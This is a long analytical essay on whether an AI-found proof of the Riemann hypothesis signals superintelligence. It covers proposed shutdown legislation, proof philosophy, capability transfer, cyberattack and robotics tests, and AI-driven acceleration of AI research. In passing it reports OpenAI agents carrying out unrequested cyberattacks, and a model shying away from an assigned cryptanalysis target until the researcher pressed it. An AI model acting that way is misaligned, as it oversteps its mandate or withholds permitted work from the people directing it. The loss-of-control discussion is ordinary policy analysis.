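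The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports the bill. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 that both countries would destroy their medium-range missiles, and each side's inspectors watched the other comply. Sanders's ban would bind American companies as soon as it became law, whether or not China had agreed to anything. Dangerous AI programs would also be harder for inspectors to count than missiles, though inspectors could look for the large data centers needed to train them.

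The argument about control gives supporters a better answer. People who fear losing to China assume that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to use it. If nobody can control such a system, an American one would endanger Americans too, and China's leaders would have the same reason to avoid building their own. This answer works only if both governments believe the danger is real. It also does little to address weaker AI that would still be useful to an army, which the pause on advanced development would also delay. Coxon thought that agreements between American laboratories had become more realistic since the summer's hacking incidents, but that the United States was not on track to prevent a global race.

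In September, Ansari and 40 other representatives asked Trump to lead international efforts on AI safety. Trump has partly acknowledged the risks. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes him as a supporter of rapid development who wants to stay ahead of China but has shown some openness to guardrails. Sanders thinks Trump understands little about the issue and worries mainly about how a slowdown would affect the economy.

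The administration has been less hands-off than Trump's words suggest. Its Commerce Department issued the June order because it judged the guardrails on Anthropic's models too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. The White House therefore accepts that the government may sometimes take a model out of use. It disagrees with Lieu about whether Congress should specify in law when and how the government can do so.

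### Who would hold the power

Zuckerberg's warning against an extreme concentration of power applies to governments as well as companies. An agency that approved every advanced model could favor firms with political connections. A Homeland Security secretary with a kill switch could use a minor incident as a pretext to silence a company that had criticized the president.

Sanders answers that power is already concentrated in "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" whom nobody elected. A complete ban would also prevent everyone, including the government, from having superintelligence. It would have to cover the military, because an exception would give the state a monopoly on the most powerful technology ever built. The sponsors' summary refers to any "person or entity" and lists no exceptions, but it doesn't mention the armed forces either.

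Lieu and Moran put more checks into their bill. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown, and report each order to Congress. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the request to reconsider would not suspend the order, and if the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as denied. Keeping the order in force makes sense if a dangerous system is loose, since even a few days' delay could be disastrous. But a company shut down for political reasons could lose its customers before a judge heard the case.

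## The case that the proof says little about control

The bills in Congress and the companies' own proposals respond to a fear that AI will soon be too powerful to control. Several critics accept that Claude's proof passed every check but don't think it supports that fear. Two philosophers argue that code nobody understands is not a real proof. Some AI researchers think mathematics suits machines unusually well, which would make success there a poor guide to how well they can do other work. Other critics suspect the people giving the warnings are protecting their businesses.

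### Whether people have to understand a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede define a proof as something that people can share and follow, and that gives them insight into why a theorem is true. Claude's Lean code does not meet that definition, because nobody has read all 17 million lines.

The argument starts from the observation that most knowledge depends on trusting other people. A patient who takes a new drug trusts the regulator that approved it, and the regulator trusts the staff who ran the trials. Mathematics is different, at least in principle, because a reader can check a proof alone. One example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying the primes on any finite list together and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors must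 all be missing from the list. A reader who follows this doesn't have to trust anyone, and can adapt the idea to show that infinitely many primes are one less than a multiple of 4.

Claude's proof offers neither benefit yet. Programs have confirmed that the hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms, but Kevin Buzzard says "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

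De Toffoli and Duede also question the usual view that formal proofs are the ideal. Journal papers leave gaps, rely on unstated assumptions and often contain small mistakes. The standard explanation of why mathematicians can still trust them is that somebody could turn each one into a formal proof with enough work. On this view, a published paper is a sketch of a formal proof. AI now produces formal proofs in bulk, and many mathematicians are unhappy with the results, so De Toffoli and Duede think the profession may want a different ideal.

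Other mathematicians and scholars have similar concerns. The Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines for AI in mathematics from June 2026, gives proof two purposes, "certainty and understanding". According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, expressed a similar concern in an open letter. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warned eight months before Claude's proof that an AI proof might pass formal tests and remain "strangely unsatisfying". Martin Paul Eve (2026), who studies academic publishing, wrote that the AI proof gives people "just an answer", while Alessandro Masullo's unfinished draft would let them understand the result.

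One reply is that a checked result is true whether or not anyone understands it. Lowell Schoenfeld's limit on the error in counting primes is now proven for every number from 2,657 up, and a programmer who has never heard of a theta lift can rely on it. Sometimes people need only that assurance. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) gives the example of program verification, where engineers want a guarantee that complex software is correct but may have no intuitive proof of it. An airline that wants to know whether its autopilot can freeze in flight doesn't need an elegant answer. Even so, the paper recommends pairing formal proofs with ones written for people.

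De Toffoli and Duede could accept all of this, since their complaint is about how people justify a belief, and a belief can be true without being well justified. But their definition has the odd consequence that the Riemann hypothesis would remain unproved until somebody wrote an account people could follow, even though it would already be pointless to search for a zero off the critical line.

Mathematicians had a similar dispute after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting it meant changing what "proof" means, because no person could survey the whole argument. Mathematicians now call the result a theorem anyway, and they will probably treat the Riemann hypothesis the same way.

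The lack of human understanding may also be temporary. Some Fields Medalists are starting to understand the proof, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026). Part of the difficulty may be stylistic. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* found that AI tends to rebuild results from the foundations where a person would cite a known theorem, and readers who expect this may find such proofs less baffling. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, argued in a lecture last summer that his profession should give more weight to explaining and refining results. He wants each result to get "its right proof rather than its first proof", McBurnett reports.

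The dispute over whether the result counts as a proof doesn't settle how powerful AI is. Matt Blaze (2026), a computer scientist, wrote on the day of the announcement that the philosophical questions were separate from how important a correct proof would be. Claude has the same abilities whether mathematicians call its code a proof or just an answer. Similarly, a bank would still lose its money if an AI found a way into its computers that no engineer could explain.

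De Toffoli and Duede were responding to headlines about a threat to mathematics, and their argument would do little to change Wang's view. In a line Lichtenberg quoted, Wang wrote that the discovery came with the help of "an alien mind that we don't understand". The philosophers agree that people do not understand what Claude did, but Wang treats this as a reason for alarm.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

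A more direct objection to Wang's argument is that mathematics is unusual because a program can check whether an answer is right. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, made this case in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He published it the same day as Wang's essay and did not mention Wang. He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought many people had misinterpreted it.

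Automatic checking greatly extends what an unreliable model can do. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of a small theorem in only one attempt out of 100. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and Lean will identify any correct proof. Now suppose the same model writes a contract clause that would hold up in court one time in 100. After 500 attempts it would have about five good clauses, but nobody could be sure which ones they were until a dispute reached a judge. The model would seem much better at mathematics than at law, even though its success rate per attempt was the same.

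Marcus adds that Claude and Alpöge could use Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people formalized over many years. He doubts that Mathlib would be much use in biology, business or robotics, and medicine has nothing like it. He also argues that Claude would not have needed a mathematician like Alpöge to direct it if artificial general intelligence had arrived, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

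Marcus thinks the closest precedent is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It won by brute force, and its method turned out to have little use outside chess. The neuroscientist Tony Zador makes the same comparison in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Deep Blue searched possible moves far more deeply than any person could, and he thinks proving a theorem may be somewhat similar.

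Tao said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. It may still have made a new connection, which would fit Alpöge's account of combining two very different ideas. This agrees with Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which in August described AI as very strong at searching and recombining existing ideas but weak at building new theories. If recombination was enough, the hypothesis was a less demanding test of intelligence than Wang assumed.

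The same history is a reason to distrust predictions about what AI cannot do. Zador recalls that Tao said on an October podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. The August essay also warned that the limit it described might not last long. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software and prose. The specialized parts of the work that Marcus describes were Lean and Mathlib.

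Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected more bluntly that weekend, though he was replying to Elon Musk, not Wang. Musk had announced on X that superintelligence was here. LeCun replied that he had just learned that people had superintelligence but still no Level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, according to the Telugu-language news site Andhrajyothy (2026). Musk had predicted that Teslas would reach that level in 2021. LeCun added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and that it was better not to bring up cats. In France, Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, contrasted his joke about a "funny sort of superintelligence" with Wang's essay.

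LeCun had made the serious version of this argument before the proof. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he asked why AI could pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads but could not learn to drive in 20 hours the way a 17-year-old can. He answers that AI is "missing something big", a deep understanding of the physical world, which animals get by observing it and acting in it. He thinks progress will depend on "world models", systems that simulate how objects move and interact.

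This is a good answer to Musk, who said that superintelligence had already arrived. But Wang said only that it was arriving, and he would probably count driving as know-how and experimentation. He and LeCun disagree about what AI lacks. If LeCun is right, better plumbing will not be enough, and superintelligence is further away than Wang thinks. But an AI does not need to drive to escape control. The OpenAI agents that carried out unrequested cyberattacks needed only computers and a network connection.

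Christophe Sola, who objected to ranking all human activities by difficulty, answered Wang directly. He considered Wang's claim a projection that was plausible for some kinds of work and uncertain for others. He still thought Wang had raised a formidable question about what happens if technical decisions outpace democratic control.

AI is also harder to control when its work is hard to check. Mathematicians can rely on Claude's proof without trusting Claude, because independent programs have examined every step. No such program can establish that a hospital's AI gives advice in the patients' interest. If work outside mathematics is hard to check, AI may improve at it more slowly, but people will also find it harder to notice when the AI goes wrong. Marcus himself says that current AI isn't trustworthy enough for many uses. So his argument gives a reason to expect superintelligence later than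 Wang does, but no reason to expect that people could control it.

### Who gains from the warnings

Unnamed analysts in The Korea Daily suspected that OpenAI wanted to shape future rules and hold Anthropic back. They also thought technology leaders were voicing concern to deflect growing criticism of their companies. Scrutiny had increased since the Democrats won the midterm elections, and Anthropic was attracting attention with the proof and its first sale of shares to the public.

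Wang's employer, Meta, plans capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, or roughly $370 million to $400 million a day. Lichtenberg notes that the company has raised the bottom of that range in every quarterly report since January. Investors who wonder whether the money is well spent may be reassured to hear that superintelligence is close, even as part of a warning.

Anthropic had an interest in publicity for the proof itself. In Defector, a pseudonymous writer hinted at a link between the announcement and the share offering. If the proof was meant to impress investors, it had little immediate effect. Marcus wrote that it had hardly moved Anthropic's stock price in after-hours trading. The timing does not affect whether the proof is correct, and outsiders have checked the proof on their own computers.

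The analysts' suspicion fits OpenAI better than Wang. Shared limits could slow a rival, but Wang praised a rival's achievement extravagantly while that rival was seeking investors, which seems unlikely to hold it back. His essay also prompted a call in Congress for a ban that would close his own division. A company can also attract attention without warning people. Musk, who also owns an AI business, celebrated instead, and Giella described him boasting the same day about SpaceX's plans for superintelligence.

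Even a strong motive weakens only the claims that depend on the speaker's word. Wang offers no private evidence about whether people could control a system vastly more capable than they are, so readers can judge that for themselves. But his statement that the technical problems of making AI more capable are "likely solved" may draw on what he has seen inside Meta, which outsiders cannot check. Meta's spending is a good reason to treat that statement with caution.

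The sceptics have interests too. In June, LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own approach to AI (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He doesn't think larger language models will lead to superintelligence, and his company, AMI Labs, could benefit if investors came to agree. He has also criticised Wang, calling him "inexperienced" in January (Semafor, 2026, *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang*). In October he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His business interests are a reason to examine that confidence, but they don't make his argument about self-driving cars wrong.

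Commercial motives are least convincing as an explanation for warnings from people who gave up their jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Marcus, who is not an ally of the industry, featured a warning from someone who had just quit Anthropic in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026).

Resigning doesn't always remove a conflict of interest. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, left in 2024 complaining that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Coxon's fears could be mistaken, but a wish to sell Claude doesn't explain why he left Anthropic.

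## Does skill at proofs carry over to other work?

Gary Marcus thinks mathematics is a special case, while Alexandr Wang's argument holds only if success there carries over to nearly every other field. The outcome may lie in between, with AI becoming superhuman wherever a program can check its work but staying unreliable everywhere else. Such AI would not be superintelligence, but it could still be dangerous. It could become superhuman at breaking into computers, for example, because a program can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

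Success in mathematics can spread to other fields in two ways. One is what researchers call transfer: a model that has practiced proofs might get better at drafting contracts, which it never practiced, because careful reasoning helps with both. The other is that a laboratory might repeat the training that worked for proofs in another field, which requires a way to check answers there too. Wang's argument depends on transfer, because repeating the training does little for work that nobody can check.

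### How a program can train a model

After pretraining, laboratories use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. In mathematics, the reward can come from a program that compares the model's answer with a known one, or from Lean, which checks whether a proof is valid.

Laboratories publish little about how they train their newest models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely used method, group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With a program as the judge, one round works like this:

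1. The model receives a problem and writes several separate attempts, for example eight. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
2. A checker gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong attempt a reward of 0. If two of the eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25.
3. The training program subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary, which is 0.43 here. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6.
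4. The program slightly changes the billions of numbers inside the model. Tokens from attempts with positive scores become more likely, and tokens from attempts with negative scores become less likely.

The changed model then tries new problems. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from it. Laboratories therefore need many problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

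In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME, the school contest Wang mentioned, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The rewards depended only on whether an answer was right and in the required format, so the model had to learn useful ways of reasoning by itself.

Mathematics suits this method because practice problems are almost unlimited. A laboratory doesn't need to know the answers, because it can ask for a proof or disproof of a statement and Lean can check either. Checking is also fast because it requires no physical experiments. A drug trial can take years to produce one result, but if each check takes a minute, 1,000 computers can do 1.44 million checks a day.

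When no program can check the work, the reward has to come from people or another model. Suppose a company trains a model to give medical advice, using patients' ratings as the reward. Patients may rate a reassuring answer above a correct one. If they do, the model will learn to reassure them, and more training will strengthen that tendency.

### Codes, computers and exams

One of AI's best results outside pure mathematics is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer confirm that a message or website comes from its supposed source. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard that would resist quantum computers, and its designers included Leo Ducas, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

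*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. One agent rejected the idea as infeasible. A second agent made it work, and the two agreed on the attack after exchanging messages. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about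 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Anyone with a large enough computer can test this result by running the program and seeing whether it recovers the key. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The HAWK result is therefore good evidence that Claude's ability extends beyond traditional theorems, but the task is still close to mathematics, and a program can check the answer.

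The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack needs too many encrypted messages for anyone to run it. Claude developed it in about a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) judged the HAWK and AES results to be very different in quality. AI can evidently produce good work that is slow to check, but its makers then take much longer to find out whether the work is good.

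Historical ciphers are further from mathematics, because solving one can require knowledge of old spelling, names and events. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of these ciphers that fall. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September. Solvers can also check a key by whether it produces readable text, since a wrong one usually produces gibberish.

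Skill at hacking matters more for loss of control than skill at proofs. Britain's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, an imitation company network whose design had passed a security review. The institute planted no way in, so a model had to find a real one, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not necessarily do the same.

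OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists cybersecurity among the model's main strengths. That ability is dangerous, but it did not necessarily carry over from proofs, because OpenAI may well have trained the model on similar tasks. Outsiders would need to know what the training included to tell which.

This objection applies less to ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to explore unfamiliar games to discover how to win. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% using an adapter from OpenAI that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and the computing was expensive. The adapter is an example of what Wang calls plumbing. However, as with proofs, it is clear when a model has succeeded in these games.

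Humanity's Last Exam tests much broader knowledge. Its makers collected about 2,500 difficult questions from experts in more than 100 subjects and kept those that the leading models of the time could not answer. The best model in Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) scored 8%. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It could use tools, so the comparison with 2025 is loose. Even so, its score is hard to explain by skill at proofs alone, because well over half of the questions are about other subjects. But all the questions have short, known answers, so the exam does not test whether a model can choose a good subject to study.

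### How many attempts fail

News reports about AI discoveries mostly describe the attempts that worked, but OpenAI's October release also shows roughly how many failed. Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error.

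The model therefore made reported progress on about 9% of the problems. That is an impressive rate for one prompt, since some of the problems had been open for decades. But it made no reported progress on the rest, even in the field that suits AI training best. Its success on one famous problem would have been a poor guide to whether it could solve the next.

Results in cryptography are similarly uneven. Besides the HAWK and AES attacks, Anthropic reported improvements of less than tenfold on several other systems, including the SHA-1 hash function. Claude was able to find the AES attack, but at first it misjudged whether the problem was worth attempting. In early runs it wrote that the cipher was too well studied to yield anything new and tried to switch to an easier target, and the researcher had to keep telling it to look for a result worth publishing.

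### Choosing between research proposals

Most intellectual work involves judging which problems are worth attempting, and these judgments are hard to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such judgments about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a defense scores well in tests but new attacks still get through.

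Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and a model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

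A model that scores below chance may be favoring something the experts ignored. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was wrong on most of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The experts and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some of the poor performance may therefore come from following the prompt too closely, which could be easier to fix than a general lack of judgment.

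The scores are also imprecise. With 92 pairs, a model's result could easily be 10 points too high or too low, so the newer models may not be worse than Fable 5. The human standard is unreliable too, since the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

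TASTE tests one part of Wang's argument. Wang thinks AI mainly lacks know-how, so giving models examples of the experts' judgments should help. The examples helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. Several models used them to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, a shortcut that doesn't require understanding what makes research good. A few examples are much less than years of experience, but in this case extra know-how did not reliably improve judgment.

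Models do better when their judgment is tested by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgment by the results of the experiments a model chose, and the best model beat human experts. Results are less clear-cut for predicting the direction of a whole field. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its specific approaches much less well. This does not prove the models' ideas were bad, since a good idea may be one that nobody else has had yet.

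Tests on ordinary office work gave a similar result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them lead the group's index of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz likewise found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful.

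### Controlling a robot

Robots are a harder case for the view that only checking matters, because a program can easily check whether a simulated robot has put a plate in a dishwasher. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Models practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. They then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

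GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model did very badly at household chores. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Clothes change shape when a hand grips them, which probably makes them much harder to handle than abacus beads.

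This fits Yann LeCun's view of what AI lacks, but the gap is closing quickly. By August, Anthropic had found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and advertised its skill with computers. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five tries it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

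More systematic tests also show rapid progress. The robotics company XDOF had models control a real two-armed robot in 16 tasks and repeated each task 30 times. The success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every system designed specifically to control robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

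This is some of the best evidence for transfer, unless OpenAI trained Astra heavily on robots without saying so. A general model overtook specialized ones at work very different from proving theorems. However, the transfer may have come from better spatial reasoning rather than from mathematics.

### What would settle the question

The results make more sense if how easily work can be checked affects how fast AI improves at it more than how good AI already is. Models at first did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, Zero Energy and XDOF's robot tasks, which all have a clear measure of success, but newer models did much better within months. On TASTE, where the only measure is what experts prefer, newer models have not improved. Marcus is therefore right that mathematics has an unusual advantage, but many other kinds of work share it to some extent, including some he expected to be difficult, such as robotics.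 Wang is right that progress is spreading well beyond mathematics, but his claim that it will reach every field has much less support.

A laboratory could test transfer directly by taking two copies of one model, training only one of them further on proofs, and comparing how well they judge research proposals, legal arguments and business plans. If the copy with extra training improved on all of these, Wang's view would become much more believable. If it improved only at mathematics and programming, Marcus would have the better explanation.

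The test would need to be larger than TASTE. With 1,000 independent pairs of proposals, the margin of error would fall from about 10 percentage points to about 3, enough to distinguish a small improvement from luck. Each model should also have the background documents, tools and time that a human expert would have, so that a lack of these could not explain a failure.

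## Can AI take over AI research?

The runaway self-improvement that Alexandr Wang fears cannot start until AI does much of the work of AI researchers. People often mix up three claims about this. The most modest is that AI speeds up research, as better laboratory equipment would. The second, much bigger claim is that AI can do all of the research, including deciding what to study. The third is that the gains compound, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. This may not happen even if the second claim is true. For example, a laboratory could double its pace once and stay there, which would be a large gain but not a runaway loop.

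### How much work the agents do

In September, OpenAI announced an automated research intern, which it described as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) included tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November and covers where its agents do well and badly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished a task without anyone intervening.

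| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate rose partly because models improved and partly because the mix of tasks changed. If researchers stopped giving agents the kinds of task they usually fail, the rate would rise even with the same model. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI program judge whether each task succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the published rates were too high.

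Agents' results also vary widely by task, which the averages don't show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. This doesn't equal the work of five or six extra colleagues, because an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails. In September, people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

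Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time people spend on them, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Tests outside the laboratories can make agents look more capable than they are at everyday research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) put this at 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's newer agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The main reason is probably that test tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the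 result, whereas a researcher's request may depend on months of unwritten context.

Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work are not a reliable alternative. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and question wording of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that it was weak evidence. OpenAI's survey has a similar problem because respondents did not have to act on their answers. The median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents.

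### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall speed of research comes from an outside study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Claude for the work but no payment.

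METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including models that Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The estimate depends on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

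METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check how well the redacted evidence supports them.

Some of the hidden material does not support Anthropic's public account. The company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*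 (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The faster progress may instead have come mostly from reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering, rather than from AI helping researchers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount a year later, perhaps because it had only then begun to benefit from the same technique.

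A new kind of training can have such an effect. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is about the current acceleration and draws on data that nostalgebraist has not seen. Nobody can rule out either explanation with the public data alone.

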